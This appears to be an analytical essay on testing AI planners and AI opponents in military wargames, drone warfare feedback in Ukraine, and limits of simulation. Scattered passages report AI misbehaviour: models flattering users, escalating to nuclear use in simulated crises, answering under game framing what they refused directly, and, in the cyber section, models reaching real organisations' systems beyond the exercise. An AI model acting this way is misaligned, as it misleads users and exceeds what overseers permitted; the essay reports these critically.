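The 97 per cent is also the highest score among seven teams' tools, so it is subject to the optimiser's curse. If all seven tools had a true rate of 90 per cent and the graders examined 30 plans from each, the best would score about 97 per cent on average. Such luck could explain a few points of the winner's score, but not its 49-point lead over the human planners.

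### What counted as a viable plan

The Air Force used expert judgement to grade the DASH-3 plans for "viability and tactical validity", but its public accounts do not define either term. The errors it has described are mismatches between a plan and known facts, such as the wrong sensor for the weather. A viable plan therefore seems to be one that the available forces could carry out without an obvious blunder. Nobody flew the missions, and the published scores do not show whether the plans would have succeeded against an enemy trying to stop them.

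Graders also cannot catch an error in data they share with the planner. The DASH-3 briefing included each weapon's probability of defeating a given target. If a similar briefing had listed the Sparrow missile's success rate in production tests, 57 per cent, a planner could reasonably have assigned two missiles to each enemy aircraft and expected to destroy 82 per cent of them. An expert using the same figure would have called the plan valid. At the rate recorded in combat over Vietnam, 13 per cent, two missiles per aircraft would destroy only 24 per cent.

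Henley explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the DASH simulation also could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The one error that Claude had described in detail after DASH-2 involved cloud over a target. The tools may have become better at handling cloud by September, or the later test may rarely have required them to.

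DASH-3 tested only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force's framework lists for producing an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The May 2026 experiment, called Multi-DASH or MASH, chained together three functions built by different companies. If each function were right 97 per cent of the time and nobody caught the mistakes, the chain would be right about 91 per cent of the time, and a chain of 13 such steps only 67 per cent. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a battle manager who praised the tool's "accurate options", but the official analysis was unfinished and the article gives no error rate.

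Another DASH experiment later in 2026 came closer to a two-sided contest. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that it focused on game theory and included supply problems and rules of engagement that changed as the scenario ran. Veteran operators from the host unit wrote the scenarios. They probably know real operations better than a software company does, but the Red side they wrote could still do only what American officers had thought of.

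### COA-GPT in StarCraft and at Fort Irwin

The US Army's research laboratory has described its planner in more detail than the Air Force has described the DASH tools. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave the language model GPT-4 Turbo a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of every unit's type and position. The prompt also contained excerpts from Army doctrine on manoeuvres such as flank attacks and on defensive tasks. Within seconds, the model returned several courses of action, each with a name, a purpose and one order for every friendly unit. An order could be to advance to a point and fight whatever the unit met on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. A commander could then ask for changes in plain English.

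Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial science-fiction game. The game's tanks, with altered range, speed and damage, represented M1A2 Abrams tanks. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. Each unit followed its order until the battle ended or a new plan arrived.

The simulator scored each plan. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and 10 for each retreat across a bridge. A tank company that crossed the river and was destroyed on the other side without hitting anything therefore scored zero, the same as one that never moved, though a real commander would not consider those outcomes equal.

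The enemy was also easy to plan against. The game's built-in AI moved its ground forces to fixed positions at three crossings and opened fire when friendly units came into range. Its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. COA-GPT knew where every enemy unit was, so the enemy could not deceive it.

Goecks and Waytowich report that COA-GPT outperformed earlier AI methods and produced good plans faster than an expert. Some of those plans were revised using human feedback, which the researchers standardised into two sets of instructions. The first was to attack the enemy aviation unit with both friendly aviation units. The second was to send the scout to one bridge and most of the other forces, in two groups, towards the enemy artillery. These instructions were specific advice on how to win that battle, so whoever wrote them deserves some of the credit for the revised plans.

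COA-GPT's scores are less likely than those of a search program like EURISKO to reflect exploitation of flaws in the simulator. COA-GPT wrote its plans from doctrine and human comments, and the simulator scored them only afterwards, so the model could not search through thousands of battles for such flaws. But a planner that draws on existing doctrine is also less likely to invent a new way of fighting.

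In July 2026 the Army took COA-GPT to Fort Irwin, California, for Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experiment. Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) presents the software there as a way to study how soldiers and AI plan together. The laboratory let several people at different headquarters draw on a shared map to make their intentions clear to the software. It evaluated soldiers' experience of the planning process but published no figures on the quality of the plans.

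Fort Irwin also hosts the National Training Center, which has a highly practised mock enemy. The Army could have given one unit a plan from COA-GPT and another a plan from its own staff, then sent both against that enemy. The laboratory's announcement doesn't describe any such test. The language model in the 2024 paper is now several generations old, and a current one would probably write better plans. A live contest would test whether those plans could beat the mock enemy.

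### Chinese planning systems

Chinese researchers have published work on similar systems, but English-language information about it comes largely from the press. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a team at the Chinese military's National Defence University had built a virtual commander for computer wargames. The virtual commander made the decisions a senior officer would normally make, and the team limited its memory so that it would forget things, as people do.

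In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used the language model DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The researchers said human planners would have needed 48 hours, which would make the system 3,600 times faster. Like the American figure of 400, this number describes how quickly a computer can work through options. The 10,000 scenarios would help find a plan's weak points if they differed in ways that matter in war, but minor variations on one set of assumptions would add little to the first hundred.

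### The Marine Corps's game-theoretic opponent

The Mindgame tournament is a better test of how well an AI handles an opponent who responds. People play online against an AI built by Strategy Robot, a company founded by the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. According to Harper, players can ask a language model between games what they did well and badly. The tournament is due to end in April 2027, so overall results are unlikely before then.

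The measure is again a simulator's score, but a good score is harder to get against human opponents. In StarCraft, COA-GPT's enemy guarded the same bridges every time, whereas a Marine who loses to the AI can try something different the next day. Over four months, the players may find a weakness like the one that let people beat the Go program KataGo. This would be more likely if the organisers let them play many games against an unchanged version of the AI and share what they learned.

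Whichever side wins, the result will depend on the wargame software, Command Professional Edition. An AI that beat every Marine might have won by exploiting an error in how the software models missiles. The organisers could check whether the AI's best plans still win after changing the missile model and giving the plans to human players.

### Language models as the enemy

Strategy Robot's AI relies on game theory. Many other projects use language models to play the enemy because these models can negotiate, explain their reasons and respond to moves that no programmer listed in advance. Most of the published tests concern nuclear crises, which differ greatly from battlefield tactics, but they show how much a model's behaviour depends on how researchers set up the game.

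*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) summarises an early experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents ran eight countries. All five language models they tested escalated in some way, even when the scenario began neutrally and peaceful options were available. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises.

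League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same but did not find it at first. Their scenario gave two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, an old and bitter border dispute. In the first version, the AI players set their own goals and avoided war, though they did carry out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

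League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives cause the escalation, not a tendency in the models themselves. Other analysts blame the training data, in which writing about coercion and deterrence is far more common than writing about how to calm a crisis. League and Dawson acknowledge that a few runs of each version cannot settle the matter. If they had made three runs with the instruction and three without, and three of the six had ended in nuclear use, there would be a one in 20 chance that those were the three with the instruction, even if the instruction had no effect. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Payne's models had specified goals and chose from a menu of actions, while League and Dawson's models mostly had no specified goals and could propose any action.

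If a single instruction can turn a cautious Red into a reckless one, a concept that depends on Red backing down could pass or fail because of one sentence in the prompt. The analyst writes that sentence, even though intelligence agencies may be unsure of the real enemy's goals.

The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asks nine models to advise a country called Alpha in a contest over a fictional resource. The models choose a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch a nuclear weapon). The researchers fix the earlier rounds and change only the language of the prompt, so any difference in the tenth round comes from the language. The rest of the paper's title suggests asking in Japanese. Several models also refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but would consider the same decision as a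 move in an academic game. Refusal would be a serious fault in a simulated enemy, because a real enemy would not refuse to discuss its options.

The rules of this game favour escalation. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and a launch eliminates the other country and ends the contest. A model may recommend a launch because it has a dangerous attitude to nuclear war or because launching wins the game. *Age of LLM* (2026), a test in which models fight each other with limited knowledge of the enemy's position, faced a similar ambiguity. It initially reported a failure of deterrence, but withdrew that interpretation after tracing most of the effect to the game's mechanics, which keep missile launches secret.

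In the same test, only three models could carry out a military attack that needed several coordinated steps, with tanks and air-defence missiles advancing together. Models also gave orders that broke the rules, and the software discarded those orders. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre had comparable trouble in November 2025, when it let AI play an entire wargame without people. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports "strong narrative coherence but critical procedural failures". The AI told a convincing story of a war while playing the game wrongly, so an officer who read only the story might not have noticed the errors. Results improved considerably when the staff supplied the rules in a more structured format, so better preparation can probably fix much of this.

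### How models compare with human players

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between human experts and language models. They gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the discussions and choices of similar teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but they differed significantly in particular actions and strategic tendencies. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. The researchers judged the models against the behaviour of human experts in a game. Those experts were mostly American, so a close match would not prove that a model could play a Chinese general.

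Lamparth's team tried and failed to make models act as pacifists and sociopaths, which bears on the Air Force's current plans. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis office, told an audience in November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate". He hopes AI can help by playing commanders and operators with different personalities, according to *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026). Newer models may be much better at this than the ones Lamparth's team used. The Air Force could find out by checking whether a cautious persona and a reckless one make different decisions.

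Niewood also said that the Air Force will use the same AI tools to develop ideas for Blue and for Red. This would save money, but a tool that misses a countermove when playing Red will probably miss it when planning for Blue too. Waugh and colleagues' poker experiments suggest that leaving out an opponent's options does more harm than leaving out one's own. Using a different model for Red, or some human Red players, would reduce the risk.

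Some critics think that no improvement in the software will be enough. In *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) argues that wargames resemble real decisions because people approach them as a question of survival, carry grudges and forget things. The argument mainly concerns matrix games, in which players argue for what their actions should achieve instead of looking up the result in a table. Forgetting is probably the easiest of these traits to imitate, as the Chinese team tried to do. The point about survival is weaker than it seems, because human players are not in danger either. League and Dawson note that games push people towards action in a way that reality does not.

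### The case for AI opponents

Human wargames are expensive, so analysts often base a conclusion on one or two of them. League and Dawson point out that players' backgrounds and moods affect the result, and that even a well-funded programme could not repeat a human game often enough to separate those effects from the ones under study. With AI players, an analyst can run the same crisis a hundred times, change one condition and run it another hundred times. Their own three versions are a small example of this, and a few hundred more runs would do much to explain them.

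An AI opponent can also try moves that officers would reject as foolish or unfair, and unlike the umpires at the Midway wargame, it has no superiors to offend. But it might still be deferential, because language models tend to agree with the people who use them. A staff that asks a model to criticise the general's plan should therefore check that the criticism is equally harsh when the model isn't told whose plan it is.

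A hundred games against one model are less varied than a hundred games against different people, because the model repeats the same patterns in every game. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) warn that players may learn to beat the machine instead of the enemy, and that people accept verdicts from a computer that they would have disputed if an expert had given them. All three teach at the US Naval War College, which had faced criticism for being slow to adopt such technology, so they were also defending their own methods. They support using models for narrower jobs, such as working out which sensors can detect which ships.

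They also quote Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US fleet in the Pacific during the Second World War. He said that players at the college had refought the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks, in which pilots deliberately crashed into ships. The players achieved that variety with model ships on a floor and no computers. A language model today could easily suggest kamikaze attacks, because the tactic is in its training data. It is much harder to test whether a model would suggest a tactic that nobody has used yet.

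### AI in actual combat

*AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, praised an AI tool used in combat. Conley said that necessity had led the command to use the machine-learning tools available to it. His judgement is based on a real operation, so it is closer to war than any DASH score. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many aircraft would have survived anyway.

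No armed force has publicly reported using an AI-designed operational concept in combat. A small trial might have been kept secret, but a concept on the scale of AirLand Battle would be difficult to conceal because it requires new doctrine, training and often equipment for many thousands of people. The use of an AI-generated course of action is easier to hide, because a staff could take one from a planning tool, change two of its routes and issue it as its own work. Some staffs may already have done so. Analysts could learn from the result only if they knew what the software proposed, what the staff changed and what the troops did.

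## Whether real-world feedback can be replaced or shortened

Armed forces get real-world feedback on a concept from live trials and from combat. This feedback can reveal things the modellers never thought to include, but it is expensive and slow to get, and in combat people die. AI might reduce the need for it, either because a good enough simulator could replace it or because a clever enough planner could learn from a few trials what armies now learn from years of war. How far this is possible depends on the operation, and it is much easier for breaking into a computer network than for conquering a country.

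### How little a few trials can show

Whole concepts are rarely tested. The Millennium Challenge exercise cost $250 million and produced one result, which the controllers had arranged. A battle also reveals the concept to the enemy, so the next test is against a better-informed opponent.

Suppose a concept succeeds in all of n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

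highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten straight successes can't rule out a failure rate of 26 per cent, though they don't make it likely. AirLand Battle was used in one large war, in 1991, and succeeded. By itself, that success can't rule out a failure rate of 95 per cent.

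The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but battles in the same war are not, because they share an enemy, a climate and often a commander. If the results of any two battles in a war have a correlation of 0.3, 30 battles provide about as much information as 30/(1 + 29 × 0.3), or roughly three, independent ones. Thirty victories over one demoralised army may therefore be weak evidence of success against another.

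Counting only victories ignores most of the information in a battle, though. Analysts learned a lot from the single fight at 73 Easting, but they needed a simulator to estimate how a better-prepared enemy would have done. Detailed feedback reduces the number of battles an army has to fight to test a concept, but it means relying on a model again.

### Combat results that misled people

For the first two years of the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) judged its night bombing largely by its crews' reports. In September 1940 Sir Richard Peirse, then vice-chief of the Air Staff, assured Winston Churchill that the bombing was effective because it was planned and relentless. In the summer of 1941 David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, compared 633 photographs taken by night bombers that June and July with the crews' claims.

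The Butt Report of August 1941 concluded that only a third of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in five under a full moon, one in fifteen with no moon, and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's hazy industrial heartland. A circle with a five-mile radius covers more than 75 square miles, so many of the crews that came within five miles must have bombed open fields.

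Peirse, who by then led Bomber Command, replied that such poor accuracy could not have produced the damage "known to have been achieved". Another senior officer suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Sir Arthur Harris, who later led the command, thought the cameras went to the best crews. Nobody had assigned the cameras at random, so the figures could have been biased in either direction, but hardly by enough to make the crews' claims credible.

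The photographs led the RAF to treat navigation as much more urgent. They could not show whether bombing would defeat Germany, so the Air Staff used a model to judge that. In November 1940 German aircraft had dropped about one ton of bombs on Coventry for every 800 inhabitants. The planners' index showed the city's activity falling by 63 per cent and taking 35 days to recover. They assumed that the effects of repeated raids would accumulate until, after a sixth, a town was beyond recovery. At the Coventry ratio, attacking 43 German towns with 15 million people would require 18,750 tons of bombs a month. Since the planners expected only a quarter of the aircraft to attack their targets, they asked for 4,000 heavy bombers. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, told Churchill that such a force could break Germany in six months.

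This model was fitted to real raids and was still badly wrong. The planners had data on the effects of single raids, mostly on British towns, and extrapolated to six raids on German towns. Churchill objected to expressing confidence "in terms of arithmetic". He pointed out that bombing had strengthened British resolve, and that pre-war forecasts had led the government to provide hundreds of thousands of hospital beds for air-raid casualties, of which no more than 6,000 were ever needed. German arms production rose until the middle of 1944, although it might have risen further without the bombing. Photographs could show within a day where a bomber had been, but evidence about whether bombing would break a country took years, and historians still argue over it.

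Estimates of bomb damage remained unreliable even with better cameras. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its troops out of Kosovo. General Henry Shelton, the top US officer, announced in June that the campaign had destroyed about 120 tanks. After a review that September, NATO put the number of tanks hit at 93. *Newsweek* reported in May 2000 that US Air Force investigators on the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks.

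NATO's count of 93 tanks and the investigators' count of 14 wrecks both have known biases. Pilots' claims tend to be too high because the Yugoslav army set out dummy tanks and several pilots could claim the same real one. The wreck count is a minimum because the army could tow away damaged tanks before the investigators arrived. Air attack on hidden tanks would appear more than six times as effective in a simulator fitted to NATO's count as in one fitted to the wreck count. The outcome of the war doesn't show which count is more accurate, because Yugoslavia's withdrawal of its troops is consistent with either.

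Software could now compare thousands of images with pilots' claims overnight, a job that took Butt weeks. But an AI system trained on the claims would have learned to repeat them.

### Fast feedback in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine produces feedback much faster. Both sides fly thousands of small drones a day, many of them first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target using video from an onboard camera. With so many flights, a unit can measure the success rate of a new antenna or warhead within days.

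Commanders sometimes changed broader tactics almost as quickly. The *Washington Post* reported that after four days of failed armoured attacks in the 2023 counteroffensive, Ukraine began sending infantry forward on foot in groups of about ten.

Combat data soon go out of date because the enemy learns from the same fighting. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the American Excalibur guided shell hit its target 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 per cent six weeks later because of Russian jamming. He estimated that a new weapon in Ukraine had only about two weeks of peak performance before countermeasures appeared. If Excalibur's hit rate fell steadily, it averaged 38 per cent over the six weeks, more than six times the final rate, so including the older results would make an estimate of its current performance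 less accurate.

Ukraine also uses its combat records to train AI. Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of the video-collection system OCHI, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had gathered two million hours of footage from more than 15,000 drone crews. Developers can use such recordings to teach software to recognise a camouflaged vehicle, or to guide a drone over the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts its radio link. Under a government scheme, units earn points for strikes they can prove on video, which they exchange for equipment. Crews therefore have much more reason to film their successes than their failures. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets.

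These recordings are good training data for recognising a tank under a camouflage net, because tanks will look much the same next month. They are much less useful for predicting a battle with ten thousand coordinated drones, because no such battle has been recorded.

### Ukrainian drone crews at Hohenfels

An army can also bring in people who have learned from another country's war. In May 2025 Estonia held an exercise called Hedgehog. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Operators Defeated NATO Combat Group During Joint Exercises* reports that it involved more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. The organisers invited Ukrainian drone operators, some of them brought temporarily from the front. One Estonian officer said the aim was to create friction, stress and mental overload as quickly as possible. Babel reports that the Ukrainian and Estonian crews "destroyed" two battalions in a day,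 with about half as many drones as they would have had on a real front.

A year later, on the Swedish island of Gotland, a Ukrainian pilot who had been fighting in Donetsk only weeks earlier tracked down a Leopard 2 tank soon after it set off. The Kyiv Independent reported this in *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game*.

The best-known case is Combined Resolve, held in April and May 2026 at the US Army's training centre in Hohenfels, Germany. Alistair MacDonald, Lara Seligman and Daniel Michaels first reported it in the *Wall Street Journal* that August, and Salinas's *American Tanks and Soldiers Overwhelmed by Ukrainian Drones in War Games* summarises their report. About 3,500 American personnel, mostly from an armoured brigade based in Texas, faced the centre's usual mock enemy, reinforced by Ukraine's 412th Regiment, known as Nemesis. Reconnaissance drones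 easily spotted the dust from the brigade's heavy vehicles, and attack drones followed. Officials briefed on the exercise said the Ukrainians had eliminated the whole brigade.

The drones carried no live explosives, so an observer typically awarded a kill when one hovered over a vehicle or came close to it. "Dead" units returned as new ones to keep the training going, as destroyed tanks had returned at midnight in the American manoeuvres of 1941. An observer who awards a kill for a close approach assumes that the drone would complete the last few metres and its warhead would work. In Ukraine those steps often fail, particularly against armour. However, most of the failures that Watling and Reynolds counted happened earlier in the flight, and a drone that got close at Hohenfels had already survived any jamming. The number of kills was probably too high, but it is harder to attribute the ease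 with which the Ukrainians found the vehicles to the scoring.

Captain Allan Watson, who led one of the brigade's companies, disputes the newspaper's word "drubbing". In Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine’s ‘Nemesis’ drone hunters. Here’s what really happened*, Watson writes that the company changed its methods within hours. It spread out, hid its Bradley fighting vehicles under trees and left the roads for wooded gullies, at times crossing 40-degree slopes. Drones still found the vehicles, but by Watson's account only troops on the ground could exploit the sightings, and the drones went away when the company went after their crews. Watson was defending the company's reputation and saw only part of the exercise. The press reports also describe the Americans attacking a defended position, whereas Watson's company spent its first days in defence.

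They agree that the Americans improved. According to Salinas, the troops reran the scenario over two weeks and got better at dispersing, hiding and jamming. Midway through, the Ukrainians changed sides and helped the Americans attack with drones. In real combat, a brigade would not have had a second attempt. Exercises like this can therefore replace some of the feedback from combat, provided that the troops playing the enemy have recent combat experience.

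Field exercises cannot show whether the Ukrainian experience applies to a different war. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game* describes a dispute over this. Some American officers think drones dominate in Ukraine only because the front hardly moves, and that tanks would recover their value in a war of movement. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, thinks drones are the reason the front hardly moves. The training area at Hohenfels, at 14 by 27 kilometres, is too small to test what would happen after an armoured division broke through.

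Armies also take much longer to reorganise than to change tactics. Watson's company could move its Bradleys under the trees in an afternoon. ABC News' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills* (2026) describes the next large exercise in Germany, in August and September, where about a dozen Ukrainians advised an American airborne brigade. Roughly half of the brigade's engagements began with drone contact, yet an Army official said that leaders still had to decide how to structure ground forces for drone warfare, beyond adding drones to existing battalions.

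### Why the bottleneck may last

The British military historian Michael Howard gave the classic argument for relying on wartime correction in *Military Science in an Age of Peace*, a lecture published in 1974. He compared a peacetime planner to a sailor in fog who works out the ship's position from its last known one. The error grows as the peace lasts. A small war elsewhere occasionally provides new evidence, but it may be hard to interpret, as the argument about drones and tanks shows. Howard was tempted to declare that whatever doctrine the armed forces were working on, they had "got it wrong". He argued that what mattered was their capacity to get it right quickly once war came, and that peacetime study should keep the doctrine from being too badly wrong.

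AirLand Battle is the obvious counterexample. *Lessons from the Past*, an essay from the Association of the United States Army, says the doctrine took 13 years and three manuals to become "right enough", in 1986. An Army study of the Gulf War later found that the fighting had matched the manual with "remarkable fidelity". The essay calls that verdict too generous, since the doctrine had little to offer the planners of the 1989 invasion of Panama and did not address problems that armies later faced in Iraq and Afghanistan. The doctrine also drew on the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which American officers had studied closely, down to walking the battlefields. The case suggests that a peacetime army can get a doctrine right for one well-defined problem if it has 13 years and can study another country's war.

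Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve in most kinds of work. Chess is an exception because its rules are complete, so an AI system can surpass people by playing itself. Self-driving cars took decades because developers had to find rare failures on real roads without causing too many deaths. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so a model cannot learn it from text. New knowledge in areas such as medicine and economic policy will still require experiments on people, which are slow however clever the experimenter is.

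They explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and war differs from their examples in ways that make learning faster in some respects and harder in others. Safety rules slow down civilian trials, but a country fighting for survival will accept drones that fail most of the time, which is partly why Ukraine learns so quickly. On the other hand, an enemy studies its opponent and adapts to defeat it, a problem that self-driving cars don't face on the road.

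The enemy's secrecy is a harder limit. Suppose Red picks one of eight sectors of the front at random, places its reserves behind it and hides them perfectly. Even a superhuman AI would have only a one-in-eight chance of guessing the sector. Real commanders do not choose purely at random, and moving a division leaves tracks, fuel orders and radio signals, so a better analyst could beat those odds. But the improvement depends on these traces, which Red can reduce or fake.

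Red's reaction to a new concept can be even harder to find out, because Red may not have decided on one yet, in which case no document or intercepted message could reveal it. A good model of Red's commanders might still predict the reaction, as the Marine Corps University game did for Russia's opening moves in 2022, but an army would have to act on that prediction without being able to check it.

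### How intelligence might make up for missing data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks people greatly underestimate how much a superior mind could infer from a little evidence. In the 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, he wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he pointed out that AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, surpassed all human knowledge of the game in about a day.

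Information theory supports part of this claim. Suppose a planner has 1,000 concepts and no reason to think any one is more likely than the others to be the best. A trial that gives a reliable yes or no can at most halve the list, so any planner, however intelligent, needs about ten trials to find the best concept. If each answer has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, it carries only 0.28 of a bit of information, and the minimum rises to about 36 trials. But Yudkowsky's webcam provides far more than a yes or no. A single video of a failed attack contains distances, speeds, mistakes and reactions, and an AI system might extract much more from it than a staff officer does. The system would also start with reasons to favour some concepts, because it would have read all the published military history.

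The apple analogy doesn't hold for war because an enemy adapts. A falling apple follows the same law in every frame, so the third frame helps predict the fourth. Excalibur's performance in its first week was a poor guide to its performance in its seventh because Russian engineers had developed countermeasures in between. AlphaZero is a poor comparison for a similar reason, since it had the complete rules of Go and nobody knows what rules will govern the next war.

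With better reasoning, armies could have discovered much of what surprises them in war earlier, including fibre-optic drones. In 2024 Russia began using FPV drones that the pilot steers through a thin glass cable trailing behind them, so radio jamming has no effect on them. A simulator in which all drones used radio would have left them out, however widely its designers varied the strength of the jamming. But armies had steered missiles through wires for decades, so anyone looking for a way to beat jamming could have thought of the cable. An AI planner with broad knowledge could have proposed it years earlier, and engineers could have used a test range to measure how often it snagged.

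Planners can also feed simulators data from outside their own armed forces. The Pentagon already draws on the war in Ukraine for its live exercises. In classified drills at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, US forces simulated a large drone attack based on Ukrainian tactics, including those of a 2025 operation against Russian strategic aircraft, according to United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) reports that a small British company with front-line Ukrainian experience won a Pentagon competition for attack drones in February 2026 with a score of 99.3. One winner is weak evidence that combat experience made the difference, and the company won on a test range rather than in combat.

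Another approach is to assume the simulator is wrong and look for concepts that work anyway. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a version called robust decision making. Analysts test each plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions, then use a program to find the conditions under which it fails. For example, a plan might fail only if Red can jam satellite links for more than six hours. The analysts then know to investigate how long Red can jam the links, and one trial or intelligence report on that question may be more useful than a large general exercise. The method removes the need for real-world feedback on assumptions that turn out not to matter, but it cannot find a failure that none of the models can represent.

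A bad model may also predict the winner correctly if one side's advantage is large enough. Under Lanchester's square law, a force with twice the enemy's numbers wins unless each enemy soldier is more than four times as effective as each of its own. Under the linear law, the limit is two. If analysts don't know which law applies and could be wrong about the enemy's effectiveness by a factor of three, a two-to-one advantage may not be enough. At five to one, the limits are 25 and 5, so the larger force wins under either law. Before the 1991 Gulf War, even the forecasters who greatly overestimated American deaths expected the coalition to win.

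But that advantage came mostly from wealth, training and numbers, which the planners could assess beforehand. An advantage that comes only from a clever concept found by a program is less trustworthy, because a search through thousands of designs favours those that the simulator overrates. A weaker country hoping that AI will make up for its lack of tanks would be relying on this less trustworthy kind of advantage.

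Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these views in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. He lists several limits, including the speed of the physical world, missing data, the unpredictability of some complex systems, laws and people's habits. In the short run these hold back even a brilliant system. Over time the system finds ways around many of them, though never all, for instance by inventing a laboratory test that replaces a slow trial on animals. Amodei guesses that AI could speed up progress in biology about tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of it into 5 to 10.

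This argument is stronger for biology than for war. A laboratory can run many experiments at once, and cells, unlike an enemy, don't deliberately hide their mechanisms or develop new ones in response to published research. Amodei's framework still suits the military question better than either extreme, because it focuses on which scarce factor limits a particular task.

### From computer networks to campaigns

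Simulation is most convincing for cyber operations, because the practice target can run the same software as the real one, including its errors, whereas a robot simulator only approximates friction. An attacker can practise on the copy thousands of times without alerting anyone.

Events in 2026 showed that such skills can carry over directly to real systems. AI models broke into demanding simulated company networks without human help. In other tests, models got into real organisations' systems, in some cases because a configuration mistake had connected the exercise to the internet. Nobody had first corrected these models with data from the real targets, whereas engineers had to correct the racing drone Swift with real-world data.

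Those targets were not a fair sample of military networks, and an attacker can copy a network only as accurately as they know it. A closed network may run unknown software, and its staff may notice an intruder and pull out a cable. A copy is even less able to test the political effect of an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010, was reportedly tested beforehand on real centrifuges of the same type. It probably wrecked about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months and continued enriching uranium.

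Real trials of drones and jamming are cheap and plentiful, so there is less need to replace them. But their results go out of date within weeks, so AI is likely to help most by shortening the time between a failure at the front and a new version of the software, which closely fits Howard's advice.

In air combat, engineers can fly their own aircraft as often as the budget allows, but they mainly lack knowledge of the other side's equipment. Armed forces can sometimes get this knowledge before a war. From 1977 to 1988, the US Air Force secretly operated Soviet-built MiG fighters in Nevada, and almost 6,000 American aircrew practised against them. This taught them much of what they would otherwise have had to learn in wartime about how a MiG turns and accelerates. It taught them less about how Soviet pilots would fight, because Americans were flying the MiGs.

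A large ground campaign is the weakest case for simulation. Armies rarely fight one, and each changes the participants so much that the next is a different test. The outcome depends on whether conscripts hold their positions, whether allies keep sending ammunition and whether civilians resist, none of which an army can measure on a test range. Almost every argument for doing without real-world feedback is weaker here, because even a superior AI would have few recordings to study, simulation models tend to rely on the same guesses, and the enemy may have thought of something that none of them include. An overwhelming material advantage still counts for a lot, at least until the enemy's army has collapsed, but it was no substitute for knowing what would happen in Iraq after Baghdad fell in 2003.

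### Slow feedback and missing information

People who call feedback a bottleneck often mean one of two things. The first is that armies are slow to collect information that already exists or that a trial could produce. Intelligence and money can shorten this delay. The second is that some information does not exist before the war, or the enemy can keep it hidden whatever anyone does. Intelligence and money can then only help an army prepare for several possibilities.

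Much of the feedback in the historical cases could have come sooner. A few realistic firings in peacetime would have exposed the Mark 14 torpedo's faults, and the RAF could have put cameras on more of its bombers in 1940. In both cases senior officers resisted the bad news, and faster computers would not have made them more willing to accept it.

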